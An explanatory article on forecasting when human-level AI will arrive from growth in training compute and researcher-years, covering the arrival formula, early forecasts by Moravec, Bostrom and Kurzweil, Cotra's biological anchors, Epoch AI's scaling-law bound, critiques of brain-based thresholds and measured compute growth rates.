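# Forecasting when human-level AI will be ready from growth in compute and researchers

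## What a forecast from resources claims

A resource forecast uses growth in computing power, researchers, money and other inputs to estimate when a technology will be developed. Forecasters have used the method mostly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Some have applied it to whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer.

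The forecaster starts with how much of the resource developers use today and how fast that amount is growing. The forecaster then picks a threshold, an amount that would be enough for the technology or at least necessary for it, and calculates when growth will carry the resource past it. Turning that date into a date for the technology requires assuming that the technology will work once developers apply that much of the resource, or that it can't work before they do, and data about growth can't establish either assumption.

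Most of these forecasts count compute, or computing power, partly because it is fairly predictable. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy argued in 2016 that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years than which kind of machine will do the computing. Inputs are also easier to observe than abilities. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, but warn that the level of an input does not uniquely determine what a system can do.

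The forecaster also has to define what counts as human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues use "AGI" for systems that perform most economically valuable work at human level or better, which is probably a lower bar than being able to do virtually any cognitive task. The choice of definition can change the forecast date considerably. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasts from compute normally predict when the first system will have the ability, though its developer might keep it in-house for some time.

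### Units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. A total in FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures speed. A machine that runs at 10^18 FLOP per second (a 1 followed by 18 zeros) does about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days. The speed and the total are easy to mix up, partly because writers use "FLOPS" for both.

Early forecasters estimated how fast the brain computes, in operations per second or in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and worked out when a computer would match it. Recent forecasters mostly use training compute, the total FLOP used to train one AI system. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) credits this change to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed to train a brain, whereas earlier writers had estimated the compute needed to run one. Training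 compute excludes experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory uses to test research ideas.

Better methods also let developers get more from the same hardware. Suppose algorithmic progress lets them reach the same performance with a third of the compute they needed a year earlier. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then does what 3 × 10^26 would have done with the older methods. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated base year. If physical compute grows 4x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 12x. A threshold in effective compute needs a base year, because 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods and 10^30 FLOP with 2026 methods are different amounts of effective compute.

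The unit of human effort is the researcher-year, which is one researcher working for one year. Cumulative researcher-years are the total worked so far.

### The arrival formula

If a resource stands at some current level and grows by the same factor every year, then after a number of years it equals the current level times that factor raised to the number of years. Setting this equal to the threshold and taking logarithms gives

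years = log(threshold / current level) / log(yearly growth factor)

Only the ratio of the threshold to the current level matters, and the logarithm can have any base. For example, a rise in training compute from 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). These numbers are illustrative, and 10^30 is not meant as an estimate of the threshold for AGI.

| Yearly growth | Years from 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP | Extra years if the threshold is 10^33 |
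|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| 4x | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 12x | 3.7 | 2.8 |

The last column shows why many forecasters find the method attractive. At growth of 12x a year, an error of three orders of magnitude in the threshold moves the forecast by only 2.8 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that, at the slower growth rates of the 1990s, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power would shift the date by three to five years. At a panel discussion, *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than the inventor Ray Kurzweil supposed. Kurzweil replied that being wrong by a factor of a thousand would add nine years to his forecast, and being wrong by a factor of a billion would add twenty-six.

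The arithmetic is right, but it depends on growth continuing at the same pace for the extra years. Suppose compute grows 12x a year until it reaches 10^30 FLOP, and then money or electricity runs short and growth drops to 1.5x. The same three orders of magnitude would then take 17 years instead of 2.8. Kurzweil also assumes that the brain differs from the computer only in having more of the same thing. If Rothstein's "intricate" means that nobody knows how to write the program, a higher threshold doesn't really capture the worry.

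An error in the growth rate, unlike one in the threshold, scales the entire forecast time to the threshold. In the example, lowering growth from 12x to 2.5x a year adds a little over six years, more than twice the effect of the thousandfold error in the threshold. The effect of a growth-rate error is larger when the threshold is further away.

Cumulative totals need a slightly different sum, since even a workforce that never grows keeps adding to the total. A field with a steady 10,000 researchers needs 20 years to add 200,000 researcher-years. If its workforce grows steadily, the total it adds is the starting workforce times (growth factor^years − 1), divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor. With growth of 10% a year, the same 200,000 takes about 11 years. (These figures are illustrative too.)

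### The first forecasts

The roboticist Hans Moravec was working along these lines by 1976. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) put estimates of the processing power of nervous systems next to a section on how fast the power of computers was growing. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a personal computer to match the brain's power in about forty years. (Kokotajlo and colleagues list the 1988 prediction as AGI in 2010, which doesn't fit that passage.) In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, and expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach that figure in the 2020s. Moravec wrote in the first sentence of *Power and Presence*, a book chapter from the same year, that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". Moravec's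 later account of the revisions, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, shows how the formula can tolerate error. A new way of scaling from retina to brain had set a new threshold, but data from the 1990s showed the cost of computing falling faster than before, and the date for a $1,000 machine still came out at about 2030.

Bostrom's 1997 paper is the clearest early example of the whole calculation. The fastest supercomputer then did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom used a low threshold of 10^14 (Moravec's figure) and a high one of 10^17, and assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months. This gave 2004 to 2008 for the low threshold and 2015 to 2024 for the high one, though the formula gives dates up to two years earlier. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and a growth rate that was itself rising, and expected $1,000 to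 buy that much computing power around 2023. The AI researcher Shane Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, projected supercomputers at 10^18 FLOP per second by 2020 and concluded that computer power was unlikely to remain an obstacle to AGI, which left the problem of finding the right algorithms. Legg's most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036.

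### Earliest dates and latest dates

Suppose 2033 is the first year in which a developer trains a system with 10^30 FLOP. If that much compute is sufficient for AGI, AGI exists by 2033 at the latest, and somebody may have built it earlier with less. If that much is necessary, AGI cannot exist before 2033, but it might come decades later or never. The calculation gives a single year for AGI only if 10^30 FLOP is both necessary and sufficient. If it is neither, the calculation doesn't constrain when AGI arrives.

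A forecaster can't determine from growth data whether 10^30 is more than enough, too little or irrelevant. The forecaster has to argue that from other evidence, such as comparisons with the brain.

A large enough machine may exist for years before anyone applies it to AI. Moravec thought that the supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power and expected their successors to pass it within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He therefore based his forecast on when a machine as powerful as the brain would cost $1,000. Bostrom allowed up to ten years between the first sufficiently fast supercomputer and AI researchers getting time on one. A latest date for human-level AI should therefore be counted from when developers start using the resource for that purpose, and it may also have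 to include the months a training run takes.

Algorithmic progress makes it harder to defend an earliest date for human-level AI than a latest date. An amount of compute that is sufficient with today's methods will stay sufficient, because better methods only reduce the amount needed, but an amount that is necessary with today's methods may not be necessary next year. A forecaster who bases an earliest date on physical compute therefore has to argue that no method discovered before that date could work with less compute. Stating the threshold in effective compute helps, but the forecaster then also has to forecast algorithmic efficiency.

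Whether a threshold is cautious depends on the claim it is used to support. Kurzweil called the figure of 2 × 10^16 "conservatively high". A high figure is cautious in an argument that a computer will have enough power by a certain date, but not in an argument that AGI can't come sooner, since AGI might need less power. Kurzweil described hardware of the brain's capacity as necessary but not sufficient, which would support only an earliest date, and a deliberately high figure is weak support for that.

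Kurzweil and Bostrom both knew that human-level AI would also need software, and treated it separately. Kurzweil expected it to come from scanning and reverse engineering the brain. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that neuroscience would take fifteen years, until 2012, to learn enough about the brain's architecture and learning rules. A technology that needs several things is ready only when the slowest of them is. On Bostrom's numbers, hardware meeting the low threshold would be ready between 2004 and 2008, so neuroscience would set the date. With the high threshold, hardware would set it. A supercomputer passed 10^14 operations per second by 2005, but Bostrom's postscript of that year reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. A 2008 postscript gave superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field) less than a 50% chance by 2033, a much less confident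 forecast than the hardware dates alone would suggest.

Some reject both the claim that more computing power is enough for human-level AI and the claim that it is necessary. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (May 1976), a reply in the files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argues that nobody could guarantee human-level intelligence from the ideas of the time even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. It also argues that the computers of 1976 could achieve human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. Anyone who accepts both arguments should not infer a date for human-level AI from the growth of computing.

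Legg's view falls between Moravec's and McCarthy's, and most later forecasters are probably closer to it than to either. More compute gives researchers a stronger tool for finding algorithms and lets them succeed with less efficient ones. On this view, each extra order of magnitude of compute makes success more likely, but there need not be a sharp line at which AGI becomes possible. The threshold in the formula then represents a range of possible thresholds.

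### Calendar years as a clock

Given these difficulties, one might instead ask researchers how far the field has come, as the economist Robin Hanson did. He asked AI researchers he knew what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10%. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and the full set of answers Hanson collected between 2012 and 2017 gives an estimate of 372 years.

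The problem is that computation for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold over those 20 years, so "the same pace of progress" means progress while compute grows a thousandfold every two decades. Over 372 years, that growth would multiply compute by about 10^56. A more careful calculation gives a similar result. If world output grows 3.5% a year and spending on the largest training run grows with it, spending rises by a factor of about 10^5. If the price of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years, a dollar buys 10^48 times as much, for a combined factor of 10^53. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP, so the largest training run at the end of the period would use 10^76 FLOP.

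Doing that much computation on ordinary computers would take more energy than has ever reached the Earth from the Sun. The requirement can't be anywhere near that high, because evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation.

The argument holds only if growing compute was driving the progress. Someone who thinks that AI advances mainly through ideas, which arrive at their own pace regardless of hardware, can accept the 372 years without being troubled by the 10^76. Hanson cannot easily make this reply, because he has suggested that better algorithms come largely from better hardware, which lets researchers explore more ideas. He has also measured the remaining distance as about twenty doublings of the world economy, which is already a forecast from resources, though one with an enormous threshold. Those doublings would take three centuries at present growth rates, but he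 reckoned that if brain emulations appeared halfway through and the economy then doubled every month, the last ten would take ten months.

The 372-year figure is also the most extreme the method has produced. The same question in a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers gave 36 years, or 142 among those with at least 20 years in their subfield. The 142-year figure implies about 10^43 FLOP, which is less ridiculous but still very high.

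The answers make more sense if a researcher's sense of "percent done" doesn't rise in a straight line when inputs grow exponentially. A dollar that earns 10% a year takes about 241 years to become ten billion dollars. After 217 years it has reached only a tenth of that, and the rest takes 24 more years. Somebody who multiplied the 217 years by ten at that point would expect the whole to take 2,170 years. The researchers' other answers fit this reading fairly well, since 44% of Hanson's respondents and 67% of those in the 2016 survey said that progress in their subfield was speeding up.

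Calendar years can mislead in the other direction too, by counting time in which the resource hardly grew. Moravec made this case in 1998 against colleagues who thought that human-level machines were centuries away because fifty years of work had barely matched an insect. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI funding shrank and more groups shared it, and the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. By the resource clock those thirty years were close to no time at all. From 1990 the power available to individual programs doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS in 1998. (McCarthy, who thought the machines of the 1970s were fast enough, would presumably have blamed the programs.)

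The same dispute has come back over newer data. The evaluation group METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. METR has extended the trend in time horizons by calendar date. Kokotajlo and colleagues start from the same trend but tie it to compute and research effort, because they expect growth in those inputs to slow as chip production, investment, recruiting or energy reaches limits. If growth does slow, extending the trend by calendar date will give dates that are too early, unless AI systems speed up the research enough to compensate.

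## Deciding how much compute or research would be enough

Growth data can't show how much compute or research would be enough, so forecasters have to estimate the threshold another way. Most have started from the amount of computation a human brain does, since the brain proves that this amount can produce human-level ability. Others have used the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood, the computation done over all of animal evolution, or an extrapolation from how language models improve with scale. Converted to the total compute needed for training, these estimates range from about 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP.

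### How much computation a brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed the estimates for Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21.

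The estimate Carlsmith trusts most comes from modelling the brain's mechanisms. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and each carries between 0.1 and 2 signals a second. That makes 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs between one and a hundred FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs very roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Some considerations point to higher numbers, but Carlsmith found the arguments for lower ones stronger.

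He used other methods mainly as checks. He gives less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina or the visual cortex, which is roughly Moravec's method, because nobody is sure what the visual cortex computes or whether the retina is typical of the brain. Physics also sets a ceiling, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain has a limited supply.

All of this is evidence about how much compute is sufficient. The brain may not do a task in the way that takes the least compute, so 10^15 can't be treated as a minimum. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is necessary. His figure also assumes ample memory and fast enough connections between the parts of the machine. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so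 he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

Machines this fast already existed when Carlsmith wrote. A $10,000 graphics chip did about 10^14 FLOP per second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku did 4 × 10^17. The software was missing. Machine learning developers produce software by training it, which takes far more computation than running the result. One image classifier of the time used 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but had taken 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A forecaster who uses the brain's speed as a threshold for AI therefore leaves out training, which requires most of the computation.

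### Lifetimes and evolution

The simplest way to estimate training compute from the brain's speed is to multiply that speed by the length of an upbringing. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calls this the lifetime anchor, and it is the lowest of her six. Her target, transformative AI (TAI), differs somewhat from AGI. It is AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at roughly 30% a year. For each anchor, Cotra gives a range for the least compute that would be enough to train TAI with the methods of 2020, or with ones that researchers could design in two to five years. People quote the medians of these ranges.

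Cotra didn't think that 10^24 would be enough. GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft, had played for about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with much that a network has to learn, such as a feel for faces or for the structure of language. And human-made versions of things found in nature tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra somewhat arbitrarily added three orders of magnitude, for a median of 10^27. She then gave less probability to amounts that companies could already afford, reasoning that somebody would probably have built human-level AI already if that little compute were enough. This moved the median to 10^28.

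At the other end is evolution. The first neurons appeared roughly 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that the average one had the nervous system of a tiny worm, doing about 10^4 FLOP per second. Together they did 10^25 FLOP every second, which makes 10^41 over the whole period. (Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, gives 10^45 and mentions five anchors. Cotra's report has 10^41 and six.)

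A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence checked this figure by starting from energy consumption and converting it to FLOP at the human body's rate. It arrived at similar upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP. Both calculations cover only the animals' own information processing. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, which could take many orders of magnitude more compute.

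Cotra gave a 90% probability that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. Her main argument is that machine learning is already far more efficient than evolution was. AlphaStar's entire training took about as much computation as our ancestors' nervous systems performed in a fraction of a second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Evolution was also wasteful in ways that engineers could avoid. Population sizes depended on what the environment could support, and survival was often a matter of luck. The evolution anchor is therefore best read as a loose upper limit, whereas 10^24 is closer to what a very good learner would need.

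### The length of the task

Most of Cotra's weight is on anchors between these two. They use the brain mainly to set the size of the network, and then estimate the cost of training from experience with machine learning:

training FLOP = FLOP per second when running × seconds per data point × number of data points

A network with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs more data points. In her worked example, Cotra sets the number of data points at 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters.

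Cotra calls the seconds per data point the effective horizon length. It is how long a model has to run, in time as a person would experience it, before the developers can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback about once a second or faster, while a model that learns to run a company by running companies might get feedback only after months.

In her worked example, developers want a network that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She assumes a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in scale, with 3 billion parameters, running at 10^11 FLOP per second. It needs about 6.5 × 10^10 data points. If each data point is an hour of play, training would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million at her 2020 price. If a second of play were enough, training the same network would cost about $65,000.

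For a transformative model, she assumes 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her central figure for the brain, and about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

| Anchor | What sets the figure | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
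| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, data points of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all ancestral nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | no figure | 10% |

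Counted from the top, the weights reach half their total within the medium-horizon anchor, so the combined median is somewhere around 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP. Alexander reports that dropping all the other anchors would barely change the model's estimates, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out.

The case for a long horizon starts with the fact that neural networks learn slowly. A professional StarCraft player needs a few years of practice, while AlphaStar needed hundreds of thousands of years. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Researchers seemed unlikely to write such a learning procedure by hand, so training would have to find it, as evolution presumably did. Evolution got feedback about once a generation, which meant several months or years for the relevant ancestors.

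The horizon could turn out shorter for several reasons. A model can imitate experts, or get immediate ratings from people who know which actions help later, much as a child gets praise for doing homework. It can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them. Or it might need long experience for only a small part of what it learns. Cotra tried a simple version of this last idea, in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what is left goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes with a share of 80% and 4.4 years with a share of 20%. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

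Alexander argues that later evidence has ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and human-level AI hasn't arrived. When he wrote, they were working through tasks of hours and approaching a day, which they have since reached. But this seems to mix up two quantities. A time horizon in METR's sense is the length of task a finished system can complete, and Cotra's horizon is the length of experience that goes into one data point during training. Much of the training of these systems consists of predicting the next word. If systems trained largely on data points of a second or less can now do a day's work, that looks like evidence for a short horizon in Cotra's sense. (It isn't clean evidence, since developers now also train models on whole tasks, which gives longer data points.)

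The genome anchor is based on the idea that the part a model has to learn over long horizons may be small, because the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, far fewer than the brain has synapses. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as big as a human's, and because the theory implied that the video-game learner would have cost only two or three million dollars in 2020. Researchers had already tried to build such learners without much success.

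An error in the estimate of the brain's compute produces a larger error in the estimate of training compute. Cotra assumes that a network running ten times as many FLOP per second also has ten times the parameters and needs about six times the data, so training it takes about 60 times as much compute. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, spans four orders of magnitude, which becomes about seven in training compute.

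### A bound from scaling laws

In 2023 the research group Epoch AI published a forecast using a method it calls the Direct Approach. The method estimates how much training a model would need before its writing could pass for an expert's over the length of a scientific paper. This threshold doesn't involve the brain.

The method uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that relates a model's error to its size and its data. Epoch AI uses the Chinchilla law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

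error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and A and B are constants. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms add up to the excess error, which shrinks as the model and its data grow.

The excess error is the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to tell the model's writing from a person's. If the excess is small, the judge has to read a lot of text before becoming confident. So a forecaster can choose how long the model should be able to pass for an expert, work out the excess error that allows it, and use the scaling law to estimate how much training is needed.

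Epoch AI estimates that a human judge should need between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. The geometric mean of that range is about 21,000. Epoch AI's central guess is that people need 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, so an ideal judge would need about 400. For a judge who starts from even odds to reach 90% confidence in 400 tokens, the excess error has to be about 0.0055 per token. Reaching that error with the least compute, by choosing the best combination of model size N and training data D, takes a rough total of 10^34 FLOP.

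Someone with such a model could have it produce scientific work that experts couldn't tell from their own. Epoch AI thinks this would probably be transformative, which makes that much compute sufficient. Less may well be enough, because the model has to match human writing in every respect a judge could notice, including habits of style that have nothing to do with good science, and there may be ways to automate reasoning that take less compute than copying people that closely. The figure is therefore an upper bound. Epoch AI calls it a soft one and describes its inputs as illustrative and highly speculative, partly because the scaling law comes from internet text rather than scientific text.

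A forecast needs a central estimate as well as a bound, so Epoch AI lowered the figures. It reduced each value's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of its original size. This would lower the figure of roughly 10^34 FLOP to between 10^31 and 10^32.

The result is extremely sensitive to the guesses. Because the exponents in the scaling law are small, the required compute rises as about the 6.5th power of the length over which the model has to pass, so doubling the length multiplies the compute by about 90. Epoch AI polled its own staff to estimate how much worse people are than an ideal judge. Its range runs from about 10 times to 290 times, and going from one end to the other changes the required compute by more than nine orders of magnitude.

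Developers may also run short of data. By the rough calculation, training would take about 2 × 10^18 tokens, several million times as many as GPT-3 trained on. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* answers the general worry about data by pointing out that data needs grow only about half as fast as compute, and that developers could use video or have models generate text to train on. If neither source provides enough, 10^34 FLOP won't be sufficient, because developers won't have the data to use that much compute.

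### What the largest runs have tested

Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 used about 10^25 FLOP. That is ten times the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing, yet the run produced neither AGI nor transformative AI. So 10^24 FLOP was not enough with the methods of the early 2020s, or at least not with the one developers used, which was mostly to train models to predict text.

If Carlsmith is right about the brain, every adult reached human level on about 10^24 FLOP, with some help from the genome. A better method might still do the same in a machine. The claim that 10^24 FLOP is necessary also still stands, because only building human-level AI with less would refute it.

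Cotra's own lifetime anchor hasn't been refuted either, because its median was 10^28 FLOP, not 10^24. But her figures assume 2020 methods, so they should be compared with effective compute. If a developer trained a model on 10^26 FLOP in 2026, and algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year since 2020, the run would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is past the median. Even this wouldn't weaken her combined threshold much, because half of the anchor's probability was above the median and the anchor had only 5% of the weight.

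Training runs that fall short of human-level AI can rule out only the lowest estimates of how much compute would be enough. When Cotra ruled out the amounts that companies had already tried or could easily have afforded, the lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, the short-horizon anchor about 10%, and the others almost nothing. A forecaster who thinks 10^38 FLOP is needed has no reason to reconsider when much smaller runs fall short.

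### Whether brains are informative at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, thinks it is a mistake to estimate how much computation AGI needs from how much the brain uses. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined dialogues starting with Moravec in 1988, compares this to forecasting from the brain's power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which a powerful computer runs on 20 watts, because brains and computers use electricity so differently. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of computation. In his view, the amount an AI system needs depends on how well its designers understand what they are doing, and the brain's figure provides no information about that amount.

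In the dialogue, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy suggests treating the estimate as a soft upper bound, since new paradigms will probably be faster. Yudkowsky replies that, given how little is known, the true requirement could also be higher than the estimate. Cotra's central figure is already about ten trillion times what the earlier brain-based forecasts used, and he sees no reason to assume the gap can't be larger. Separately, he believed that her dates were too late.

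Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make. He argued that Cotra needs to claim only that training a brain-sized network in the 2020 style would probably produce transformative AI, not that developers will get there that way. If they find another way, they will presumably choose it because it is cheaper. Karnofsky made the same case on his blog, Cold Takes, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

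This seems right, but a bound supports a claim like "probably by the end of the century", not a median, and readers mostly took a median away from the report. Yudkowsky's objection also has more force against some anchors than others. It's hard to see how the number of worms in the ancient sea bears on how much compute AI needs, except as a very generous ceiling. Averaging such figures helps if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but any that are unrelated to it only add noise.

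The horizon anchors are less exposed. They take the size of the model from the brain, but the cost of training comes from experiments on real networks. The Direct Approach uses no biology and still gives figures in the same region. (That is weaker support than it sounds, as both methods stretch scaling laws roughly ten orders of magnitude beyond any run that developers had tried.)

Yudkowsky expected new paradigms that no one could fold into a steady rate of algorithmic progress. As of 2026, Alexander sees none since 2020 and thinks the scaling laws have mostly held. The obvious candidate for a new paradigm came around 2024, when developers got large gains by letting models reason for longer before they answer. This uses compute when the model runs, which a threshold in training compute doesn't count. Alexander considers the effect too small to matter across a dozen orders of magnitude. A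 critic could fairly say that it is a small instance of what Yudkowsky warned about, because it changed how much ability a given amount of training produces.

### Whole brain emulation

Yudkowsky's objection is weak when applied to brain emulation. An emulation is supposed to run the same process as the brain, so the amount of detail in the brain determines how much compute it needs. It also needs no training, so the threshold is a computing speed rather than a total amount of compute.

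*Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, gives the standard estimates of the computing speed needed to run a human brain in real time at different levels of detail.

| What the emulation models | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Neurons as simple units that send spikes to each other | 10^18 |
| The electrical behaviour of each part of each neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of the chemicals in the cells as well | 10^25 |
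| Individual molecules | 10^43 |

Each figure estimates the compute needed if that level of detail is enough, and nobody knows which level is. Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap expected it to be one of the first three, whose estimates still span seven orders of magnitude. Even the lowest is a thousand times Carlsmith's 10^15, though he asked what it takes to perform tasks as well as a brain, which is less demanding than reproducing a particular one.

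Supercomputers reached 10^18 FLOP per second in 2022, so on the most optimistic assumption the hardware is already fast enough. In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse's cortex with about 9 million detailed neurons. The human cortex has about 1,800 times as many. If the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human cortex in the same detail would take at least 7 × 10^20 FLOP per second, and more to run in real time, because the mouse simulation ran slower than a living mouse. The 7 × 10^20 figure falls between the roadmap's first two levels.

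The researchers built the mouse simulation from general data about types of neurons and how they tend to connect, not from a scan of one mouse's brain, so it wasn't an emulation. An emulation would require scanning a brain. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, based on 1.4 petabytes of images. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, which implies over 10^21 bytes of images. Someone also has to cut the tissue, image it, and correct the software's mistakes in tracing connections.

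Even a perfect map of the connections would leave out how strongly each synapse acts and how it changes with experience. These omissions matter even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and whose wiring diagram biologists published in 1986. An ordinary computer of that time could easily have simulated it at Cotra's figure of 10,000 FLOP per second, but three more decades of work didn't produce a simulation that behaves like the worm. A forecast based on compute therefore gives at best the earliest date for emulation, and how much later it arrives probably depends on progress in scanning and neuroscience.

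### Why research effort has no threshold

Nobody has a figure for how many researcher-years AGI will take. Estimates of the compute required can draw on the brain as a working example and on scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more compute, but there is no equivalent guide for research. Evolution produced brains without researchers, so biology can't provide an estimate of researcher-years. Researcher-years are also much less uniform than FLOPs. A year of work by the person who has the key idea contributes more than a year spent on something that leads nowhere, and people can tell which was which only afterwards.

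A forecaster can instead look at how long other ambitious technologies took. Tom Davidson did this for Open Philanthropy in 2021. His method starts from a first-trial probability, the estimated chance, before seeing any failures, that the first unit of effort would succeed. To choose it, he considered groups of technologies that AGI might belong to, including "ambitious but feasible technology that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to build" and technology that transforms work and society.

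From these he favoured a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for the first calendar year of serious AI research, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. On his preferred settings, a chance of 1 in 300 means even odds of success within the first 300 years. This is a kind of threshold, but it is a median with a very wide spread and isn't based on how AGI would work. He also applied the method to research effort, counting each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years as one trial. In a growing field, this gives many more trials per decade than counting calendar years.

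Davidson acknowledged that there is little evidence for the choice. The first-trial probability matters more than any other input, and he wrote that much more empirical work could be done on it. The groups also suffer from selection bias, since a list of feasible technologies contains mostly things that somebody eventually built, and abandoned projects are harder to find. Calling AGI "feasible" to put it on the list already assumes part of the answer.

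## Measuring how fast compute has grown

To turn a compute threshold into a date, a forecaster needs a growth rate, and published rates for AI compute range from about 2.5x to 5x a year. Compute would grow 10,000-fold in 5.7 years at the fastest rate and in ten years at the slowest. Much of the difference comes from whether people count the largest training run, all the compute one company uses, or all the AI chips in the world.

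### Which compute to count

Cotra's anchors estimate the compute needed to train one system, so a forecaster with a threshold like hers needs to know the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x. Its longer series, which starts in 2010 and includes other kinds of models, gives 4.4x a year.

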